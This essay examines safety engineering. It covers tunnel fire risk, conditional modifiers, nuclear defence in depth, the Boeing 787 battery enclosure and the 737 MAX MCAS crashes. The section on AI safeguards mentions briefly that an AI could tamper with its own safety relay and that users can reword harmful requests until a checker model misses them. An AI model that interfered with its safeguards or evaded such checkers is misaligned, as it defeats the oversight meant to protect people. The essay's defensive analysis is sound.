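Jahanian wanted to know how reliable automatic smoke extraction had to be. If it fails 1 time in 10, fatal fires happen 0.024 times a year, or about once in 42 years, which is 24 times the operator's limit. Jahanian then lowered the failure probability until every kind of outcome was within its limit. At 0.004, or 1 in 250, the frequency of fatal fires falls to 0.000975 a year, just under the limit of 0.001. (Elsewhere the paper gives the target as 0.0021, but both figures are in SIL 2.)

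The plant control system matters most in the final design. It fails only 1 time in 1,250, but four of the five functions need it, including evacuation and both kinds of smoke extraction. Jahanian's inputs imply that its failure accounts for about 57 percent of the remaining fatal fires. Better operator training or brighter exit signs would not prevent those deaths.

An analyst who treated automatic extraction, manual extraction and evacuation as independent would multiply their chances of failing. With the same inputs, this would give a fatal fire about once in 12,000 years instead of once in 1,000, understating the danger by a factor of about 11. The analyst would also conclude that automatic extraction could fail 1 time in 25, which is only SIL 1, and the tunnel would still meet the limit on fatal fires. At that failure rate, the tunnel would actually have a fatal fire about once a century.

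Jahanian's method still assumes that the ten parts fail independently of each other and of the fire. That assumption would be wrong if the fire burned through a power cable serving both the fans and the exit signs. The method also needs a sharp line between success and failure, which mitigation often doesn't have. Jahanian suggests counting a ventilation damper with many slats as working if at least 60 percent of them open. The calculation then treats 59 percent as a failure and 61 percent as a success, though the smoke would behave almost the same way in both cases.

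A larger omission is whether a function limits harm enough when it works, which Jahanian leaves out of the general method because it depends so much on the application. Suppose the fans nearly always start, but clear the smoke in only nine fires out of ten. Smoke extraction then fails to protect people about 1 time in 10, even if its integrity level is high. Engineers who study fires spreading between fuel tanks estimate effectiveness separately, since a fire crew with perfect equipment can still arrive too late.

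If traffic doubled and fires rose to 1.4 a year, fatal fires would rise to almost twice the limit, even if the equipment worked as well as before. The operator also set the 0.001 limit itself. Under the British test, it would have to keep adding measures until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Credits that nobody can test

Circumstances can also limit harm. A gas leak may not catch fire, and if it does, nobody may be nearby. Many analysts therefore multiply the estimated frequency of a leak by the chance of ignition, the chance that somebody is present, and the chance that this person dies. These factors, called conditional modifiers, can make a plant look ten or a hundred times safer even when no safeguard has been added.

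In *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) advise against using either one except in selected cases that someone can check in the field. They argue that a safeguard deserves credit only if somebody maintains it, tests it, keeps records and controls changes to it. A plant can test a relief valve every year, but it can't really test the chance that nobody will be standing next to a leak. That chance may also change without anyone noticing, as when a company moves an office closer to the plant.

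Whether people are present can also depend on the accident. Workers often go to a machine because it is behaving strangely. In one accident that the three engineers describe, people had gathered at a shift change to troubleshoot a problem, so two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were there at once. An analyst using the yearly average number of workers in the area would have expected far fewer.

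The engineers reviewed about 200 scenarios at one large client. The client had misused the credit for people's absence about 90 percent of the time, and the credit for processes being dangerous only part of the time in essentially every case. For instance, a chemical reaction may need cooling for only two hours out of eight, so an analyst counts only the cooling failures that begin in those two hours. That count misses a pump that broke earlier and is still broken when the two hours start.

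The 90 percent figure comes from one client, and the reviewers already disliked the practice, so it may not be typical. There is also a reasonable case for the credits, since many leaks don't ignite, and ignoring this can overstate the risk and lead a company to buy equipment it doesn't need. Bridges and Dowell advised an industry committee against publishing a guidebook on the credits. The committee overruled them because many of its members already used the credits and believed they needed the book.

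The client used them because it could not otherwise meet its target of one death in 100,000 years for each scenario. Bridges and colleagues recommend a looser target of one in 1,000 years, with credit only for things people can test. A strict target does little good if companies meet it by adding assumptions until the calculated risk is low enough.

An explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 shows how badly an assumed limit on harm can fail. Workers overfilled a petrol tank, and the spilled petrol collected within the wall around the tank, as intended. Bridges and colleagues think most analysts would have predicted a serious fire inside the wall. Instead, a series of explosions followed, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. The accident cost about £1 billion. Nobody died, but it happened early on a Sunday morning and could have killed many people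 on an ordinary working day.

Even with valid safeguards, they think the results are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and that a calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 a year is "meaningless". At that level, mistakes by the people who operate and maintain the safeguards probably matter more than anything in the calculation. They cite nuclear power, where analysts had predicted one meltdown per million reactor-years. By their count, there had been between five and eight in about 9,000 reactor-years, a rate hundreds of times higher. The comparison is rough, since it includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that American regulators never licensed. The tunnel's limit of 1 in 1,000 is high enough that they would consider a calculated risk meaningful. But the final design's calculated risk is only 2.5 percent below that limit, and the method isn't accurate enough to show that the true risk is below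 it too.

### A balance between the layers

Suppose a nuclear power station has an excellent containment building, the thick structure that should hold in radioactive material if the core melts. Its owner could argue that core damage matters less and ask to relax some of the measures that prevent it. The expected loss might well stay the same.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't accept this arithmetic on its own. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence. They should show, among other things, that the change preserves "a reasonable balance" between the layers of defence. These layers are avoiding disturbances, keeping a disturbance from damaging the core, containing the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protecting the public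 if some escapes, for example by evacuating them.

The balance need not be equal, and owners may change how they achieve it. But the NRC wants several layers partly because no analysis can show that containment alone will deal with unforeseen faults. If one layer weakens, the NRC pays more attention to the balance among the others.

The guide also restricts trading the risk of one accident for that of another. An owner who bundles several changes shouldn't accept more risk from a fairly likely fault, such as a leaking steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. This applies even if both involve the same safety function and the total risk stays the same.

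"Reasonable" is about as vague as "gross", and the guide gives no formula for it. An owner could fairly complain that the rule sometimes requires spending on prevention that the calculated risk doesn't justify. The NRC says it deliberately chose a more restrictive policy than it had to, because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry. Given the record on predicted meltdowns, I think that choice is hard to fault.

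### Putting a conventional safeguard around AI

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves, but they have no comparable way to show how often an AI system will fail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, explains that developers of machine learning rely less on a specification and more on data. If the data omits an important case, the system may get that case wrong. If the system keeps learning after testing, its behaviour moves away from what the developers tested. Some safety standards forbid AI in safety functions.

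TR 5469 covers AI used inside a safety function, AI used to help design one, and AI that controls equipment while a safety function without AI keeps that equipment safe. The last use is the most useful here because the engineer doesn't have to prove that the AI is reliable. TR 5469's section on architecture includes a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits.

A report of this kind only gives guidance, but ISO and IEC are drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists the same three uses as the report. The summary from BSI, the British standards body, also lists them and adds that the draft applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026,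 according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

Imagine an AI system that controls the heater on a chemical tank. A separate thermometer and relay cut the power if the tank gets too hot. The AI can misjudge the chemistry in ways that nobody predicted, but every dangerous mistake still has to raise the temperature, and the relay responds to that. (The relay prevents an explosion, but it is mitigation if the event at the centre of the bowtie is the AI's mistake.)

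Engineers can calculate a maximum explosion rate without knowing how often the AI overheats the tank, because the tank can't explode more often than the relay breaks. Suppose workers test the relay once a year and it has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken at any given moment. That means it breaks about once in 50 years, so the tank explodes at most about that often, whether the AI makes ten mistakes a year or ten thousand, provided that the extra use doesn't wear out the relay. Multiplying ten mistakes a year by the 1 in 100 chance would instead give an explosion every ten years, but Bridges and colleagues show that this is the wrong calculation for a safeguard that has to act so often.

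This is a strong argument for conventional safeguards around AI, but it depends on several facts about the tank. Temperature is easy to measure and reliably indicates danger. Turning off the heater is safe. The relay acts before the tank can overheat, and the AI cannot change the relay's setting or interfere with its thermometer. If it could, a fault in the AI might also disable the safeguard, and the two would no longer be independent.

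General-purpose models usually lack these advantages. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that nobody has defined the conditions in which such a model is meant to work safely, and that its many possible uses make its overall risk "intractable" to evaluate. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf also argues that engineers can't quantify these models' failures as integrity levels require, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

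Khlaaf's remedy is to assess each use separately, which can work even for a very general model. If the heater control is the model's only connection to the world, the relay protects the tank regardless of what else the model could do. This is harder when people give the model many kinds of work and many ways to act. A model that writes software or answers questions from the public can cause harm through ordinary text, and no instrument measures how harmful text is the way a thermometer measures temperature.

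Developers can use another AI model to check the text, but the second model's reliability is also hard to show, and two models that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes.

Such a checker also fails differently from a relay. A relay that worked a minute ago will almost certainly work now, so extra demands add little risk and the number of accidents has a ceiling. A checker faces new text each time, so the number of accidents keeps rising as more people use the model. If it misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, it will miss about 1,000 in a million. People can also keep rewording a harmful request until the checker misses it.

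## The Boeing 787 battery enclosure

A relay can protect a tank even if nobody knows why the controller keeps overheating it. Aviation regulators relied on similar reasoning in April 2013, when they let the Boeing 787 fly again after two serious battery failures. Nobody knew why the batteries had failed, and later investigations didn't find out either. Boeing made several changes meant to make failures rarer, and it also put each battery in a steel box meant to protect the aircraft if the battery failed anyway.

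The 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. The main battery provides backup power, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. Each battery weighs 28 kilograms and has eight cells filled with a flammable liquid, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

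A thin plastic separator keeps each cell's two electrodes apart. If they touch, a short circuit heats the cell. At about 130°C the separator melts, which lets more of the electrodes touch and produces more heat. This is thermal runaway, a rise in temperature and pressure that keeps itself going. The pressure bursts a disc in the side of the cell, venting hot gas and liquid. The heat can then set off thermal runaway in neighbouring cells.

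### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. A mechanic found two small flames at the front of the battery for the auxiliary power unit. The 183 passengers and 11 crew had already left. Firefighters took about an hour and 40 minutes to bring the fire under control, and one of them suffered minor injuries. One of the battery's eight cells had gone into thermal runaway, which spread to the other seven.

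Boeing had expected the ventilation system to deal with smoke from a failed battery. But the system's valves needed electricity, and the auxiliary power unit was the aircraft's only source of power at the time. When the unit's battery failed, the unit shut down and the valves lost power, so the same fault that produced the smoke also prevented the system from directing it outside.

Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing past 32,000 feet over Japan when its pilots got a battery warning and noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) found heavy damage to the main battery but no fire. Four of the 137 people on board had minor injuries from the evacuation.

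Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the American ones, and other countries followed. The grounding lasted more than three months, according to AIN's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014).

### Two wrong estimates

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The 50 aircraft in service had two failures in 51,662 hours, or about one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 75,000.

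The prediction came from GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. But the NTSB found no documented analysis of whether cells on an aircraft would face the same conditions. Industrial cells don't go through repeated changes in altitude, for example.

Boeing also underestimated the severity. Its safety assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would produce smoke but no fire, and wouldn't spread to other cells. That assumption rested mainly on one test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. Only that cell vented. But GS Yuasa tested an early version of the battery, at a mild temperature and without the electrical connection that grounds the battery's case to a frame on the aircraft.

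After the two failures, investigators repeated the nail test under several conditions. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company, did two of the tests for the NTSB.

| Test | Battery temperature | Case grounded? | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Typical of a flight, about 10–15°C | No | No |
| Underwriters Laboratories | 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| Underwriters Laboratories | 70°C, the battery's permitted maximum | No | Yes |
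| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators, two tests | 30°C and 70°C | Yes | Yes, both times |

The Japanese investigators thought the 2006 test had not revealed the danger because the case wasn't grounded. That seems to be only part of the explanation, since the failure also spread in an ungrounded battery at 70°C.

### What the investigators found about the cause

The NTSB concluded that the Boston fire began with a short circuit in cell 5 or cell 6. It ruled out causes such as overcharging and outside heat, but the heat of the fire had destroyed any evidence of what caused the short circuit. Investigators did find plausible causes. GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles in the electrodes or bits of metal in a cell, and its inspections couldn't reliably detect these defects. Rivets in one test battery also reached 157°C during simulated engine starts.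 The battery's monitoring system could miss such heating because it measured temperature at only two points, neither of them inside a cell.

France's accident investigators doubted some of this in comments that the NTSB printed with its report. They pointed out that nobody had found stray metal in the burned battery. They also called the short circuit a "way point" rather than a root cause, and wanted the official findings to state that the root cause was unknown.

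The Japan Transport Safety Board also concluded that a short circuit had probably occurred, and it couldn't identify the mechanism either. It suspected cold weather because both failures, and a third a year later, happened in January. Cold can make lithium metal build up on an electrode, and the metal may eventually pierce the separator. But when GS Yuasa repeatedly charged batteries in the cold, it couldn't confirm any such build-up.

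Both boards were more definite about why a single short circuit did so much damage. The NTSB attributed the Boston incident partly to Boeing's failure to require a design that limited the worst effects of a short circuit, and to the FAA's failure to notice the omission.

### The April 2013 fix

The FAA let the 787 return to service well before either board had finished. In its directive, the FAA (2013) acknowledged that investigators hadn't determined the causes of the two failures. The FAA and Boeing had instead reviewed all the potential causes they could identify and agreed on three layers of protection.

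| Purpose | Changes |
|---|---|
| Make a cell less likely to fail | Electrical insulation around each cell; locking nuts on the terminals to prevent loose connections; better drainage; a narrower voltage range and better protection against over-discharging; stricter manufacturing and testing |
| Keep a failure from spreading to other cells | More insulation between cells and around them; heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring; vents in the battery case to release hot gas |
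| Protect the aircraft if the battery fails | A sealed stainless steel enclosure around the battery case; a titanium duct from the enclosure to the outside; a metal disc that bursts under pressure and opens the duct |

The first layer is prevention, and the enclosure is mitigation. The second layer is mitigation if the bowtie's central event is the failure of one cell, and prevention if it is the failure of the whole battery. The FAA put the cost at about $465,000 per aircraft.

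Flight Safety Foundation reported that the changes took more than 100,000 hours of testing and analysis. Boeing tested the enclosure and duct twice with batteries of the old model, so the results did not depend on the new insulation. In the first test, engineers heated one cell until it vented. A second cell then vented, and a current of more than 1,000 amps flowed when that cell touched the battery case.

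The NTSB later recommended that manufacturers test the battery as installed on the aircraft by forcing a cell into thermal runaway under worst-case conditions, and show that the installation prevents any hazard from fire, escaping liquid or further cell failures. According to Boeing, its certification tests of the redesigned battery were already consistent with this recommendation. The FAA's rules didn't require Boeing to contain the failure of a whole battery to the extent that the enclosure did.

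### Narita and afterwards

On 14 January 2014, a technician in the cockpit of a Japan Airlines 787 at Narita airport saw white smoke rising from under the aircraft. One cell of the main battery had vented. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found traces of the cell's liquid inside the enclosure, but the surrounding equipment bay was clean and undamaged. The neighbouring cell had some heat damage but still worked. In the earlier incidents at Boston and Takamatsu, all eight cells had heat damage.

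So the first layer had failed, and the second and third had worked. Investigators took several cells apart but again couldn't find the cause. The bureau was satisfied that the aircraft could have continued flying safely, but still asked Boeing to make the cells more reliable, partly for the public's "peace of mind".

Records of later battery failures are incomplete. Gizmodo Australia reported that a Qatar Airways 787 had made an emergency diversion after a battery warning, and that a source knew of another battery failure at an unnamed European airline. The FAA said that the Qatar enclosure had contained the failure as intended. Neither the FAA nor the NTSB investigated, and Boeing assessed the damage itself. On 13 November 2017, a United Airlines crew approaching Paris got an overheating warning for the main battery, according to AeroInside's *United B788 near Paris on Nov 13th 2017, main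 battery overheated* (2017). The aircraft landed safely and there was evidence that the vent had worked, but it stayed on the ground in Paris for more than four days. Wandr.me's *The 787 battery incident you probably didn’t hear about* notes that the NTSB doesn't necessarily track such incidents.

An FAA spokeswoman told Gizmodo Australia, "We don't consider something an 'event' if the containment box performs as designed." This makes some sense if the only question is whether that aircraft was safe. But each contained failure also tests the enclosure and helps show how often the cells fail, and this evidence is less useful if nobody publishes a count.

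Even if the enclosure held in all four of these cases, that would be weak evidence of its reliability, because an enclosure that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 32 percent chance of holding four times in a row. At Narita it also had to contain the failure of only one cell. Evidence that the enclosure is reliable therefore has to come mostly from physics and bench tests.

### Testing the worst case without knowing the cause

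The battery stores a fixed amount of energy, 75 ampere-hours at 29.6 volts, which is about 2.2 kilowatt-hours or 8 million joules. Its liquid and plastic add heat when they burn, but their quantity is also fixed. A wrinkle, a cold night or a speck of metal might cause a short circuit, but the cause doesn't change the maximum energy the battery can release.

Engineers can therefore test an enclosure without knowing what will make the battery fail. They can start the failure in any convenient way, make sure it reaches all eight cells, and see whether the enclosure holds. Underwriters Laboratories caused short circuits by denting cells, piercing them with nails and heating them. With each method, the whole cell failed within about 30 seconds, which suggests the trigger doesn't matter much once runaway starts.

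Boeing used a bench test in 2006, in which a cell was pierced with a nail, to predict how the battery would behave, and wrongly predicted that the other seven cells would be fine. A bench test of the enclosure doesn't need that prediction, because it can assume that the other cells fail too. One of the FAA's original rules for the 787 had required protection against "the maximum amount of heat" from a short circuit in the battery or its cells, but Boeing's assessment considered the failure of only one cell.

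Although the battery's energy is fixed, the rate of release also matters, because an enclosure that survives heat released over an hour might burst if the same heat came in a few seconds. The tests therefore have to cover the fastest plausible release as well as the largest. In one Japanese test, the failure took 46 minutes to reach all eight cells. The results apply only to a battery of this size. The FAA had given the 787's batteries the same special rules as the emergency-light batteries on the Airbus A380, even though their capacities differed and its staff had noted that runaway from overcharging is worse in larger batteries.

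The enclosure's other strength is that it needs no sensor or electricity, because the pressure of the escaping gas opens the vent. The Boston fire damaged the battery's monitoring circuits, which sat inside the battery case, and the ventilation valves lost power. Like any safeguard, the vent's disc could still fail when needed, so the FAA made airlines add its replacement to their maintenance programmes. Boeing couldn't have contained the effects of the 737 MAX's flight control software this way, because the software could move part of the tail.

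### The case for finding the cause

Some airlines were unhappy that Boeing had fixed the problem without explaining its cause. "Why did the battery catch fire?" the chief test pilot of Ethiopian Airlines asked FlightGlobal in 2014. A senior executive at another airline complained that the batteries were failing more often than the design intended. An enclosure limits the damage a failure does to the aircraft, but the airline still has to divert the flight and replace the battery.

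Boeing answered that its changes "do prevent any airplane-level event", meaning harm to the aircraft or the people on it. The head of the Japan Transport Safety Board took a similar view, saying, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution," as the aviation writer Negroni reported. His board still asked the FAA to make Boeing keep studying the short circuits. The search for the cause could have taken years and might never have succeeded. Narita is good evidence for Boeing's position, because the unexplained failure happened again there and did almost no harm.

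This answer works well for fire and smoke, which the enclosure limits, but less well for the loss of the battery's power. The Japanese investigators found that a switch inside the battery could open unexpectedly when a cell vented, cutting off the other cells, and they asked the FAA to consider reassessing the risk of losing all electrical power. The 787 rarely needs its batteries in flight because it has four generators on its engines and two more on the auxiliary power unit. But both batteries are the same model, and an unknown cause, possibly a cold night or a bad production batch, might disable them together. Their steel enclosures would contain both failures, but the aircraft would have no battery left if the generators also stopped.

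## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control software

Boeing could check the 787's steel enclosure by making a battery fail inside it. On the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, the company relied on pilots to limit the harm from a fault in one piece of flight control software. Boeing assumed they would correct the fault within seconds, so it did less to prevent the fault. The assumption was wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes.

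### What the software did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air), these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

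The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches. To prevent this, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the electric controls from the stabilizer's motor.

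### How the hazard rating weakened prevention

Aviation rules tie the permitted rate of a failure to its severity. The manufacturer rates how bad each failure would be, and a worse rating means that the failure has to be rarer. These are the usual limits for large aircraft:

| Rating | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less backup equipment or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
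| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

A fleet of 300 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day would reach 100,000 hours in about a month. A given type of major failure could therefore occur in the fleet every month, but a given type of catastrophic failure should occur only about once in 900 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also quotes FAA guidance that the failure of a single component should never cause a catastrophe.

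Boeing assumed that pilots would notice a mistaken MCAS activation from the movement of a wheel in the cockpit, the change in the flight path or the force on the column. Boeing expected them to correct it and, if it continued, to follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. It therefore rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. A major rating didn't require a second sensor, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one.

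The chain relied heavily on the pilots. If wrong activations happened as often as a major rating permits, and each would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots corrected it, then keeping crashes down to one in a billion hours would require the pilots to fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. In the road tunnel calculation, Jahanian assumed that a human operator would fail 1 time in 10. Boeing didn't have to produce such a figure for pilots. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

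Boeing did rate a wrong activation as hazardous in conditions outside normal flight. But it factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

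### Testing the pilots without the alarms

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by having its engineers move the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement, or the fault's other effects. A sensor that reads too high also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

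The NTSB examined both accident flights and an earlier flight on which MCAS had also activated wrongly. On all three, the control column shook and alerts went off, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Several alarms at once add to pilots' work and make it harder to tell which procedure to follow. The fault that set off MCAS therefore also made the pilots less likely to stop it, so they were not an independent safeguard.

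Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. That figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find any studies that supported these times. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond, while airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect a fault.

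Boeing had its own contrary evidence from a November 2012 simulation of a runaway stabilizer during a tight turn. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should adopt that rating, on the assumption that some pilots would react too slowly, but they didn't. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had passed it on to the FAA.

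In Boeing's defence, it made the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Airliners had a very good safety record under these standards, and pilots often do save aircraft from faults. On the first of the three flights, the crew eventually used the cutout switches and landed safely. But the software activated several times before they worked out what was happening, and the other two flights crashed.

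### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and normal g-forces. It also raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a much larger movement in ordinary flight.

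This change also made the pilots' reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a movement of 0.6 degrees took a little more than two seconds and ended before the pilots were expected to respond. A movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. Pilots who responded after four seconds would stop it at about 1.1 degrees, but if they took nine seconds or more, the stabilizer would move the full 2.5 degrees.

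Boeing still regarded high speed as the critical case and saw no need to revise its safety analysis. This had some basis, since a small movement of the stabilizer at high speed has the same effect as a larger one at low speed. But an aircraft gains speed when its nose is down. If the pilots have used the cutout switches, they have to move the stabilizer back by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft goes faster and the stabilizer gets further from its proper position.

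The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately. MCAS moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position, so two activations could move it by 5 degrees. Boeing assumed the crew would fully undo each movement before the next, so it judged repeated activations to be no worse than one.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single bad sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. An engineer replied that this probably wasn't a safety problem, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A few days later, attendees at a meeting decided that the possibility of a faulty sensor did not require a redesign. Boeing recorded its reasoning about repeated activations in an email summary of that meeting, but not in its formal certification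 documents. After the first crash, investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations were enough to make the column too heavy to move.

### What Boeing updated, and who knew

The official accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the stronger version. The NTSB reports that pilots reevaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and that the rating stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software requirements after Revision C. Boeing added the low-speed settings in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

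Both accounts can be true. Boeing's pilots apparently tried the stronger MCAS in a simulator, but nobody updated the formal safety analysis to cover it. Boeing also didn't update the certification plans to describe the expansion to low speeds.

Accounts of what the FAA knew also conflict. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed regulators many times about MCAS's expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes, including the large increase in MCAS's ability to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). According to Courthouse News, the same investigation found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes, while certification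 engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

Boeing may therefore have told the FAA about the expansion without telling the people who needed to know. The information was scattered across many documents and separate groups. The inspector general's later report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

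Boeing's own chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

Most of the pilots who were supposed to correct MCAS didn't know it existed. Within hours of approving the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA official who handled the request didn't know about the redesign. The committee's investigators couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew. Boeing had wanted to spare pilots of earlier 737s simulator training, and its employees had worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more training and closer scrutiny.

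### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered most of the activations but only partly countered the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots more detailed instructions for handling a runaway stabilizer, including leaving the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. It planned further action, but until then it again relied on pilots to limit the harm.

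On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its two angle sensors soon gave readings 59 degrees apart. Flight data suggest that the crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They appear to have later turned the electric controls back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

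### The redesign

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with new software. As a preventive measure, MCAS now compares the two angle sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

Two other changes are mitigations. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, so repeated movements can't add up. It must also stop moving the stabilizer before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column alone. This limit depends on the stabilizer's position, whereas the old one restricted only how far each activation could move it.

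Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required special training. The aircraft still needs its pilots, but the FAA insisted that safety no longer depend on how quickly they carry out an emergency procedure.

Boeing had used similar safeguards in an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version had at least two sensors, activated only once at a time, and had limited power over the stabilizer. Pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick. Partly because of the tanker, Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS on the 737 MAX as new, even though it lacked these safeguards.

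A severity rating applies only to the amount of power a system had when it was rated, and it should not be relied on once the system gains more. The "major" rating depended on pilots being able to undo whatever MCAS did, and Boeing more than quadrupled the largest movement they might have to undo. A company that gives an AI agent wider permissions has a similar reason to check whether its human supervisors can still correct the agent's mistakes.

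A new hazard rating needs a test of the whole failure, with people who don't know what to expect, rather than a repeat of the old test. Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazard and kept the same rating, but none of the simulator tests included the alarms that a bad sensor would cause. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard for which the crew's response is a key safeguard, to see whether the hazard could actually be catastrophic.

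## Nuclear liability law and the insurance of AI losses

Insurance settles in advance who will pay for a failure, and it can also change how much care people take to avoid one.

### Insurance, mitigation and prevention

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker compared three ways of dealing with a possible loss in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Market insurance pays for the loss. What they called self-insurance makes the loss smaller, so it is mitigation. What they called self-protection makes the loss less likely, so it is prevention. (Outside economics, a company that "self-insures" usually just pays for its own losses.)

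They found that market insurance and mitigation are substitutes. Each costs money in good years and leaves the owner better off in a bad one, so an owner who has one needs less of the other. Prevention, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains, changes the probability of a loss but not its size. An uninsured owner who pays for prevention and has the accident anyway is worse off than if they had not paid for it. Insurance removes that worry, so it can lead people to buy more prevention.

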